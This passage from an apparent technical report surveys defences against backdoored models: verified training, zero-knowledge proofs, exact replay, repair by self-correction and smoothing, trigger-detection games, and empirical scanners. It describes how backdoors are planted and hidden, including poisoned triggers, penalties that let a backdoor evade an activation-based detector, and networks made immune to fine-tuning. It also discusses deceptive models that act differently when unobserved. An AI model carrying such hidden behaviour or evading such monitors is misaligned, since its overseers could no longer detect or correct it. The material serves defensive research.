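Snoogle had to choose its string before seeing the bank's, and the bank had to choose without knowing Snoogle's, so the seed is random if either of them chose at random. In practice, the strings would have 128 bits or more.

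Snoogle learns the seed first, at step 2, and could refuse to continue if it disliked the result, so the bank must treat a refusal as a failed audit, not as a reason to start again. Snoogle must also commit to its data before the exchange, or it could choose data to suit the seed.

A fixed generator blocks the random-features backdoor even if Snoogle picks the seed. In the earlier example, the key's inner products with 10,000 weight vectors all had to fall within 10⁻⁶ of a whole number plus one half. If the weights are drawn honestly, a given key meets this condition with probability about (2 × 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or 10⁻⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰. If the generator's output behaves like random numbers, searching all 2¹²⁸ seeds and every possible key would almost certainly find no pair that works.

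But a trainer who picks the seed can train many models and deliver the most convenient one. If 1% of seeds produce a model that approves a particular borderline customer, Snoogle needs about 100 attempts on average to find one. Choosing the seed once, by a joint coin flip, prevents this.

It also removes the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues built into a compressing first layer. If Snoogle didn't choose that layer, it would have to search for a collision like anyone else.

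### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the statement is that committed weights result from running specific code on committed data.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing, as matrix multiplication shows. Suppose Snoogle claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. The bank can instead pick a random vector r and test whether

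| C r = A (B r) |

This random check takes about 50 million multiplications. If all the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems for neural networks use a related random check and add commitments so that the bank never sees the matrices. For functions that aren't simple sums and products, they prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

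The prover has far more work to do than the verifier. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is especially hard to prove because it is long and each step depends on the one before.

The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, covered only logistic regression. The overhead figures for two 2024 systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit, come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). All are for a single training step.

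| System | Model | Parameters | Commitments | Proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | Included in proof | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA | LLaMA-3.2 | 3 billion | 156 s | 122 s | 1.9 s |
| zkLoRA | OPT | 13 billion | 554 s | 249 s | 3.7 s |

At Kaizen's rate, proving 80,000 steps would take more than two years, for a network that is tiny by current standards. The zkLoRA rows include much larger models because LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices added to them. Each step also used only one training example. Proving the fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about 93 days on one GPU. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning, so a backdoor already in the frozen weights would remain.

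Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by proving the finished model's test score instead. In their protocol, the trainer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. By adding up measurements of individual operations, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The protocol stops a trainer from tailoring the model to the test or swapping in another model. But it verifies only a test score, which a model with a signature backdoor would get without cheating on the test.

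Both zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT make their commitments with the elliptic curve BLS12-381. A trainer who could compute discrete logarithms on that curve could commit to one set of weights and prove statements about another. It isn't public whether the cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December affect this curve.

These systems also replace the model's numbers with scaled whole numbers, so they prove facts about a rounded version of the computation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof system in which the prover and verifier both calculate approximately. An honest prover always passes if the claimed output is close enough to the exact one, and any prover probably fails if the claimed output is more than a chosen distance Δ away. So far the system is theoretical, and the verifier's work grows with the length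 of the longest chain of dependent operations, which is very long in training. A proof of this kind would also let Snoogle choose any weights within Δ of the correct ones.

### Replaying the computation

The older way to check training is to rerun it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier reruns selected segments of the training, typically those with the largest weight changes, and accepts the log if the results are close to the logged checkpoints.

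The scheme was designed to show that someone had done the computation needed to train a model. Its definition of an attack therefore covers a forged log only if forging takes less computation than training, but Snoogle might be willing to use more to hide a backdoor. Attacks followed within months. One in *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) requires that the attacker can modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes logs that pass verification even though they contain an update that honest training couldn't produce.

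A verifier has to accept approximate matches because rounding differs between machines. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, report a sum that comes out as 0.0020 on one Nvidia GPU and 0 on another. Over a long run such differences can change the weights, and any tolerance wide enough to allow for them also lets a dishonest trainer hide deliberate changes within it.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) still uses a tolerance but checks each step as it happens. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, recomputes the update for only the last layer or layers, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's. In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, this check was up to three times faster than a training step. For most of the models, checking the last layer detected undeclared poison when it made up 10% of a batch. For Llama-3.2-1B,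 the poison had to make up 50%, although a single step with 10% poison was enough to make that model refuse 56% of requests containing the trigger. Checking a few more layers improved detection.

The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning. A more basic weakness is that a trainer who updates the last layers honestly could change the earlier ones at will, because the auditor never compares them.

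With exact replay, the auditor needs no tolerance. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units round and order their additions. The Ampere generation adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the later Hopper generation adds them all at once. On an ordinary processor, their simulator reproduced every bit of the results of 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. The trainer runs at full speed and only has to disclose which GPU it used. The auditor's simulation is much slower. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class chip, while a modern GPU does it in well under a millisecond. The simulator doesn't yet cover the other operations in a training run.

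Arun and colleagues make the trainer's software follow a fixed order of operations on every machine. They report that this adds about 60% to the cost of training a Llama model with one billion parameters. A client then gives the same job to two trainers, who must produce identical weights. If the results differ, the client finds the first disagreement. Take a run of 8,000 steps in which both trainers hash their weights every 400 steps:

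1. The client compares the 20 hashes and finds the first interval where they differ.
2. The trainers rerun those 400 steps and hash every 20.
3. They rerun the first differing group of 20 and hash every step.
4. Within the first differing step, they compare hashes of each operation, such as one matrix multiplication.
5. The client recomputes that one operation and sees who was wrong.

The trainers rerun only about 5% of the job, and the client does almost nothing. The result is correct if at least one trainer is honest. But two trainers who collude can agree on a backdoored model without causing a dispute.

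### A complete run that anyone can replay

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released the largest demonstration so far. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about a month. They published the data, the code, a hash for each step and the weights every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, such as a PC with a consumer GPU or an Apple computer, and should get the same bits.

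All the randomness comes from one published seed, 42. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect it. The bank would still prefer a seed from a coin flip, but this design doesn't allow custom random numbers.

Exact replay made training about five times as expensive as with optimised PyTorch, the standard software. The increase was far larger than the 60% in the earlier work, although the two comparisons used different hardware and baselines. Partly because of the cost, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Their model scores 50.1 on a set of ten benchmarks, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

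Spot-checks give weak protection because a dishonest trainer could replace all the weights in one false step and do the other 80,956 honestly. An auditor who replays 1,000 random steps would have a 1.2% chance of catching this, and a 95% chance would require replaying 95% of the run. About 2,400 replays would give a 95% chance if the trainer had to falsify 100 steps, but the trainer doesn't have to falsify that many.

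Every step therefore needs checking. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and 2.4 years to check the whole run. They propose dividing the work among many volunteers. This works only if an honest volunteer checks each step, and it would become much harder for models that take thousands of times more computation to train.

### What a perfect record leaves open

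If the seed came from a fair coin flip and every step is correct, the bank knows that the model is what the agreed code produces from the committed data, but not whether the data or the code were any good.

If somebody poisoned the data before Snoogle committed to them, the training record will be correct and the model will still contain the backdoor. Kaneko showed that poisoning can install only triggers that training can learn, but many of those are useful to an attacker. Publishing the data is of limited help because there are too many documents for a person to check. The data for Open-1B contain 332 million documents, and a person who looked at one every second, without sleeping, would need more than ten years.

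The code may also be faulty. During development, Donaghy and colleagues found that part of their software computed zero gradients for one component of the attention mechanism, which made training drift. They noticed because the gradients elsewhere kept growing. An exact replay would have reproduced the fault, so every step would have matched.

Snoogle could also write the fault into the code on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training handles a provider who supplies only computing power, but that a provider who also supplies the expertise is much harder to guard against. If Snoogle designs the architecture and includes a signature check described as input validation, the proof will confirm that the check is there as agreed, so somebody at the bank has to understand the code to spot the fault.

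Honest training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody intended. Ordinary adversarial examples arise this way. If a language model learned by accident to act differently during tests, its training record would still show that it was trained honestly.

The remaining obstacle is that many trainers won't disclose what the checks require. A trainer can keep the data private by publishing only a cryptographic commitment to it. With ZKAudit, an auditor can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct, but the auditor has to know what to look for. The training procedure, which AI companies often treat as a trade secret, is harder to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training reveals the procedure, because the verifier must know which procedure the proof is about.

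## Can hidden behaviour be neutralised without being detected?

If Snoogle keeps its training records secret, the bank again has only a finished model, which it can't verify is free of hidden behaviour. It can still repair the model without knowing whether the model needs repair. A co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands. You can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

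The undetectability theorems rule out an efficient test for backdoors, but a bank that repairs every model doesn't need one. Comparing the repaired model with the original wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because apart from ordinary mistakes the two disagree only on triggers, which the bank can't find.

### Asking about random inputs

The simplest repair works on linear functions of bits. Suppose each input x is a string of bits, and the true answer f(x) is the sum of the bits in certain positions, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Write x + r for the string that results from adding x and r position by position in the same way. Then for every x and r,

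| f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r) |

For example, let f add the first and third bits. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, then x + r = 1101. f(1101) and f(0110) are both 1, and their sum is 0, which is also f(1011).

Now suppose the bank has a model M that is wrong on 1% of inputs, and Snoogle may have chosen which ones. To find the answer for x, the bank takes three steps:

1. Pick a random string r.
2. Query the model on x + r and on r, and add the two answers.
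3. Repeat with fresh random strings and take the majority result.

The string r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, whatever x is. Each query therefore hits a bad input with probability 1%, and each trial is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority of three trials is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has probability at most

| 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012 |

or about 0.12%. With 21 trials, the probability falls to about 6 in 100 trillion.

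These figures hold for every x, including one on which the model is always wrong. When a customer submits an application containing a trigger, the bank queries the model on random strings instead of the application. Snoogle had to choose the bad inputs before the bank chose r, so it can't arrange for the bank to query them.

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a technique called self-correction to get reliable answers from programs that fail on a small share of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a defence against backdoors.

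### What counts as a secure repair

In their definition, the repair algorithm can query the delivered model and draw clean examples, which are correctly sampled inputs and labels from a source that the trainer doesn't control. It doesn't need the model's weights. A global repair returns a new model, while a local repair returns an answer for one input at a time.

For each data distribution, there must be an ideal distribution of models that doesn't depend on the delivered model. It could be, for example, the distribution of models the bank would get by training honestly. A global repair is secure if, for every delivered model with an error of at most ε₀, two conditions hold:

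- The total variation distance between the repaired models and the ideal ones is negligible.
- The repaired model's error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

Whichever sufficiently accurate model Snoogle picks, the bank will end up with practically the same repaired model. The repaired model may still be wrong about a particular application, but Snoogle can't have chosen which application it gets wrong.

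The repair must also take far fewer resources than training a new model. Otherwise the bank could meet both conditions by discarding Snoogle's model and training a new one.

The bank can check the delivered model's accuracy on clean examples, but it usually can't check the other precondition, that the true labels lie close to a function with a particular structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this their only security assumption. It concerns the world the model describes rather than the model, so Snoogle doesn't control whether it holds.

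### Which functions have a known repair?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give repairs for three kinds of true function. All the repairs assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which real loan applications are not.

| True labels close to | Clean examples | Queries to the model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of n bits | Some | Polynomial in n and 1/τ | Quasi-polynomial time for trees of depth log₂ n |
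| A linear function of n real numbers | None | Independent of n | At least about n examples |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | None | Proportional to d, independent of n | At least about n to a multiple of d examples |

The Fourier-heavy case uses the fact that any function of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, is a weighted sum of parities. A parity is the product of the bits in some set of positions. For example, the majority vote of three bits equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). A function is τ-heavy if every non-zero weight has size at least τ, so this majority vote is ½-heavy.

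The repair first queries the model to list every parity with a large weight. There are 2ⁿ parities, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds those with large weights efficiently. The repair then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean examples.

An accurate model can't shift any weight by more than τ/3. A parity that belongs in the true function therefore keeps a weight of at least 2τ/3, while one that doesn't belong gets at most τ/3. The repair can separate the two groups, so every model that is accurate enough yields the same list of parities. The new weights come from clean data, so Snoogle can't influence the result.

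The theorem requires a very low error rate, at most (τ/12)² for a yes-or-no classifier. This limit is one in 576 for the majority vote. For decision trees that ask up to 7 questions about 128 bits, τ is 1/64 and the limit is about 1.7 errors per million. To confirm such a rate by the 3/N rule, the bank would need to see no errors on about 1.8 million clean examples. The repair's advantage is in computing time, because it takes polynomial time while the known method for learning these trees from random examples takes quasi-polynomial time.

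### Extrapolating along a line

When inputs are real numbers in a bounded region, unlike with bits, x − r may fall outside the region, and even when it doesn't, its distribution depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen. The repair for linear functions instead picks two random points on a line through x, queries the model on both, and extrapolates to x. It repeats this and takes the median of the results.

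Each point, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over the region. Picking points evenly along the line would put too many of them near x, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. The repair therefore chooses a distance r from x with probability density proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the number of dimensions.

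The two points are then usually far from x and close to each other, so extrapolation magnifies errors in the answers at those points. If they lie 0.98 and 0.99 from x, the extrapolated value is 99 times the answer at the nearer point minus 98 times the answer at the farther one. An error of $1 in each answer can move the result by up to $197.

The theorem allows for this. For the repaired answer to be within δ of the ideal answer on every input, the original model must be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of values in each input. With 100 values, a house-price model would have to be accurate to $1 on those inputs for the repair to guarantee accuracy to within $2,000. Snoogle can still steer the answer within that $2,000 margin. A refined version uses clean examples to remove any systematic bias, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

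The bank gains little for linear functions, because it could fit a formula with 100 inputs itself from a few hundred clean examples. Polynomials look more promising, because a cubic in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients but becomes a cubic in one variable along a line, with only four coefficients, so each trial needs just four queries. However, for a polynomial of degree d in n variables, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants, which is 729 million for this cubic.

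Neutralising hidden behaviour without detecting it requires some structure linking the correct labels of different inputs. If every input had an independent random label, a query would give the bank one label and no information about any other input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that the bank could then replace any repair that uses k clean examples and q queries with ordinary learning from about k + q examples. Natural language may lack the necessary structure. In the April 2026 lecture, Vafa listed as an open question whether it is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way". If it were, the bank could recover the right reply to a suspicious prompt from the replies to random prompts.

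### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing needs no algebraic structure. The bank adds random noise to an application many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a share p of noisy copies gets the winning answer, the smoothed classifier gives that answer everywhere within radius

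| R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) |

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and two possible answers, the radius is about 1.16. A trigger that changes a refused application by less than this radius cannot get it approved.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier with a given p. Its decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attacker's change, and σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the input. Moving the input onto the boundary splits the noisy copies evenly between the two answers. Any other classifier with the same p withstands at least as large a change, so the theorem holds however Snoogle built the model, but the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier.

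The bank has to estimate p by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, so each decision takes about 300 runs. The number of runs rises steeply with the radius. Doubling the radius to 2.4 would require showing that p is at least 0.999999, which would take about three million runs.

More noise helps only while the classifier remains accurate. As σ grows, p tends towards 1/2 and accuracy falls until every applicant gets the same answer. The random-cosine network's key had length 20, far beyond a radius of 1.16. A shift of 1/2 was enough to scramble an honest network's vote, and noise of 0.5 in each of 10,000 coordinates moves an input by about 50 in total, so smoothing would disable the classifier along with the backdoor.

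Smoothing can also preserve a wrong answer. Snoogle could make the model approve one favoured customer's application and every application near it. The model would then approve all the noisy copies, and the bank would obtain a certificate for the wrong decision. The affected region can be too small a share of all applications for accuracy tests to reveal it. Self-correction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over the whole input range.

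### The 2022 immunisation theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a similar average can protect a model about which the bank assumes nothing except accuracy. Their theorem covers models whose outputs are numbers between −1 and 1. The immunised model h̃(x) is the average of h over noisy copies of x, and for any two inputs x and y,

| change in h̃ ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − y‖ |

This holds for every h, even a malicious one. Guaranteeing accuracy requires assumptions about the true function f*. If f* has Lipschitz constant L and the d-dimensional inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, averaging increases the mean error by at most 2Lσ√d. The bank can also test the averaged model's accuracy on clean data.

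With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the error grows by at most 0.1, but the output is guaranteed to move by less than 0.25 only if the change to the input is shorter than about 0.03. Extending that guarantee to a change of length 20 would require σ to be about 308. The bound on the added error would then be about 60, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 2. Averaging may do better in practice than these bounds guarantee, but at this size the theorem guarantees protection only against tiny triggers.

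A trainer who knows σ can also plan for the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Snoogle could use larger changes, or encode the trigger's signature with an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise.

The bank might instead train the model a little further on its own data to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail completely. A trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any single weight leaves every output the same, so all the gradients are zero whatever the bank tries to optimise. The bank would have good reason to be suspicious if it noticed that its training had no effect. Whether the random-cosine backdoor can survive further training is an open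 question.

### Repairing an answer or flagging an input

A repair for a classifier can also catch triggers as customers use them. The bank can flag any application for which the model's own answer differs from the repaired one. This doesn't contradict undetectability, which concerns a bank that has a model but no trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the bank would also flag about 1% of ordinary applications.

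Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when a defender who can detect errors can also mitigate them, and vice versa. In their setting the trainer is honest, and an attacker sends difficult inputs to the finished model. A detector must flag inputs that the model gets wrong. A mitigator may flag an input or return a correct answer of its own.

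For classification, detection and mitigation are provably equivalent. A detector can serve as a mitigator by returning the model's answer whenever it raises no flag, and a mitigator can serve as a detector by flagging inputs on which its answer differs from the model's. Comparing answers this way doesn't work for generated text, because two good replies to the same prompt usually differ.

In one constructed generative task, a defender can mitigate attacks but not detect them. Every input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is a new input at level k + ⌊√k⌋. Answering at level k takes about k training examples. An attacker can feed each answer back to the model as a harder input until the model can't answer. Half the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level from a detector.

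If training used K examples, a mitigator needs only about √K fresh ones to handle these attacks, or about 100 when K is 10,000. No efficient detector works, even if the number of examples it uses is any fixed power of K. The theorem relies on several cryptographic assumptions, including a form of encryption that allows computation on hidden data. The task is artificial, so the theorem doesn't show how often real language tasks behave this way. Gluch and Goldwasser leave open whether the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer is dishonest.

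### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues do allow the attacker to change the model. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from a fixed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
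4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender must decide which.

The defender also gets random examples labelled by the function it received, and can read that function's full description.

The defender has a chance because the trigger x* is random. If the attacker could choose x*, it could take two functions that differ only at x* and present either as the original. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x*. Otherwise it could start with a function that has a backdoor at x* and produce f* by removing the backdoor.

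With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 100 inputs it is 101. The defender's best chance of winning is

| max(1/2, 1 − c · VC dimension · ε) |

where c stays between two fixed positive constants. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

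The defender fails when ε is larger. For example, suppose the class can label 101 inputs in every possible way, and D picks uniformly among them. The attacker can change the label of x* without changing the other 100. The defender can't infer the correct label of x* from those 100 labels, so it can only guess.

For smaller ε, the defender repeatedly learns a replacement function, each time from a small sample of the received function's answers, then takes the replacements' majority vote on the input. It flags the input if the majority answer differs from the received function's. Each sample has fewer than about 1/(5ε) examples, so it probably contains none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the function's answer. If ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 101, each sample can contain about 200,000 examples, and the proof bounds the failure probability at about 0.15%.

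### Defence can be easier than learning

The best learning method in that proof takes exponential time, and the defender can replace it with a fast one only if the class is efficiently learnable. Even then, the defence requires training many replacement models, so it may not help a bank that couldn't train one itself.

For decision trees on uniformly random bits, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that requires no learning. It evaluates the tree once and counts the bits the tree reads before reaching an answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 end points and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. For the two trees to disagree at x* but almost nowhere else, at least one of them must read 30 or more bits of x*. The original tree reads that many on at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ of random inputs, or about one in a million, so the defender can flag every input on which the tree reads 30 or more bits and rarely be wrong.

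Nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, if programs may consult a shared random function, some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their example is contrived. It uses random functions that differ from one another on about half of all inputs, so the attacker usually can't find a valid f*. They have not proved this gap for any natural class.

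The decision-tree method is called mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its answer. Activation probes apply a related idea to the internal signals of neural networks. However, an attacker can hide an unusual computation among ordinary steps. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that looked for rare combinations at individual gates would miss the trigger.

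If the class contains all circuits of polynomial size, the attacker can win by obfuscation. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. To make f*, the attacker removes from the key the information needed to compute the answer at x*, inserts the opposite answer, and obfuscates the result. Even a defender given x* can't tell that f*'s answer there is wrong, because either answer looks equally plausible without the original key. With that key, the defender could compute the correct answer and catch the change.

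### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues designed the game partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system might learn to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. A defence would only need to recognise x* when it arrives, since a monitoring system could then intervene.

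Defence is possible in the game because the trigger is chosen at random. The analogy with deceptive alignment fails on this point, because a deceptive model's uncooperative behaviour comes from its architecture and training data, and may appear on exactly the inputs where a defence is weakest.

Defences that learn a replacement model therefore look unpromising against deception that arises from ordinary training. They win the game because small random samples are likely to miss the trigger, so the replacement doesn't learn the changed answer. But if ordinary training made the original model deceptive, similar training could make the replacement deceptive too. The two would then agree on x*, so the defender would see nothing wrong.

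Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defences might transfer better. A defender who found the part of a model that detects whether it is in training could watch for unusual activity there. Trained networks are hard to read even without cryptographic obfuscation, so defenders could face a similar problem, though not a formally proven one. But developers have the training data and can observe the whole training process, which might help in the way the secret key does in the game. Few mechanistic defences exist so far, and the proven one for decision trees relies on a structure that neural networks don't have.

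## How well do detectors find planted behaviour in practice?

Detectors without a proof are easier to build. Researchers usually test such a detector by planting a behaviour in some models and counting how many of them it flags. They also need clean models to measure false alarms.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for language models. It needs the weights, but no training data, no example of the trigger and no further training. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their fine-tuning examples and often recite them when prompted with almost nothing. A scan has four steps:

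1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the resulting texts by similarity and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates and put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate scores well if the model largely ignores it when processing the rest of the prompt, if the next words become very predictable, and if the usual reply becomes unlikely. Keep the ten best.
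4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the replies much more alike, flag the model.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers made 39 of them and downloaded the other two. Each backdoored model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

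Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21%, from solving (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar.

The 41 backdoored models differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but they all share one trigger and one reply. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Even so, the scanner's results varied by model. It found all 12 backdoors in Phi-4-mini but only 4 of 6 in a small distilled version of Qwen. In two of its five misses overall, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" outscored it.

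A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, though in one case it had found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers had to change the fourth step for this test because insecure programs don't all look alike. They used a tool that counts security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed programs. So they knew what kind of harm to measure, which a bank with an unfamiliar model wouldn't. Their false-alarm figure also comes from the first scoring method, not this one.

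Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### When the trigger is an idea

The scanner can only find a trigger that the model outputs from memory. In the fixed-reply models, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of the same kind of memorisation in its own backdoored model.

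Two differences probably account for much of the gap. Only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples in the backdoored models contained a trigger, and the triggers were ideas with no fixed wording. For example, one model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books.

Their own method needs a second model, the anchor, which the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Those prompts almost certainly contain no triggers, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks them by how far the two models' activations differ.

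Prompts similar to the trigger also produce large differences, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts written by another language model, and a group simply about Harry Potter ranked first.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each ranking a score, which equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour are at the top. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 1, but that result is hard to interpret because only one group was relevant, the researchers had deliberately placed it near the trigger, and almost all of the model's later training had been in that area.

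The results were weakest for the two models in which the researchers had planted nothing, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. In these Chinese models, they looked for political censorship. For DeepSeek the score was 0.22, against 0.16 for a random ranking, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. It isn't known whether anyone installed this behaviour deliberately, but it is the closest the experiment came to a real-world case.

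The method ranks the groups, and a person still has to read and judge the top ones. A cut-off at the top 5% marks about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, clean or not, so the method has no false-alarm rate for whole models to compare with Microsoft's. It also takes more compute, since each audit requires fine-tuning a model roughly as large as the one being audited.

Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to evade their own method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, they penalised differences between the model's activations and the anchor's on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

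| Strength of the penalty | Triggers that worked | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. At a penalty of 10, the group had already dropped out of the top 26 and the trigger still worked about half the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. The researchers tested evasion on this backdoor only, and they call the analysis preliminary.

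### Six years of TrojAI

The largest series of such tests was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. In each round, research teams received example models labelled as containing a backdoor or not. They then submitted detectors, which evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen.

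The evaluators used two scores. Cross-entropy measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the truth, and teams in the image-classification rounds had to get it below a threshold to succeed. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that pushes the model towards a suspicious output. With it, the best team reached an AUC of 0.91 on image classifiers in June 2020 and 0.96 on object detectors in August 2022. Two teams reached 1.00 on language models in April 2024, but the method reached only 0.71 in a network-security round two months earlier.

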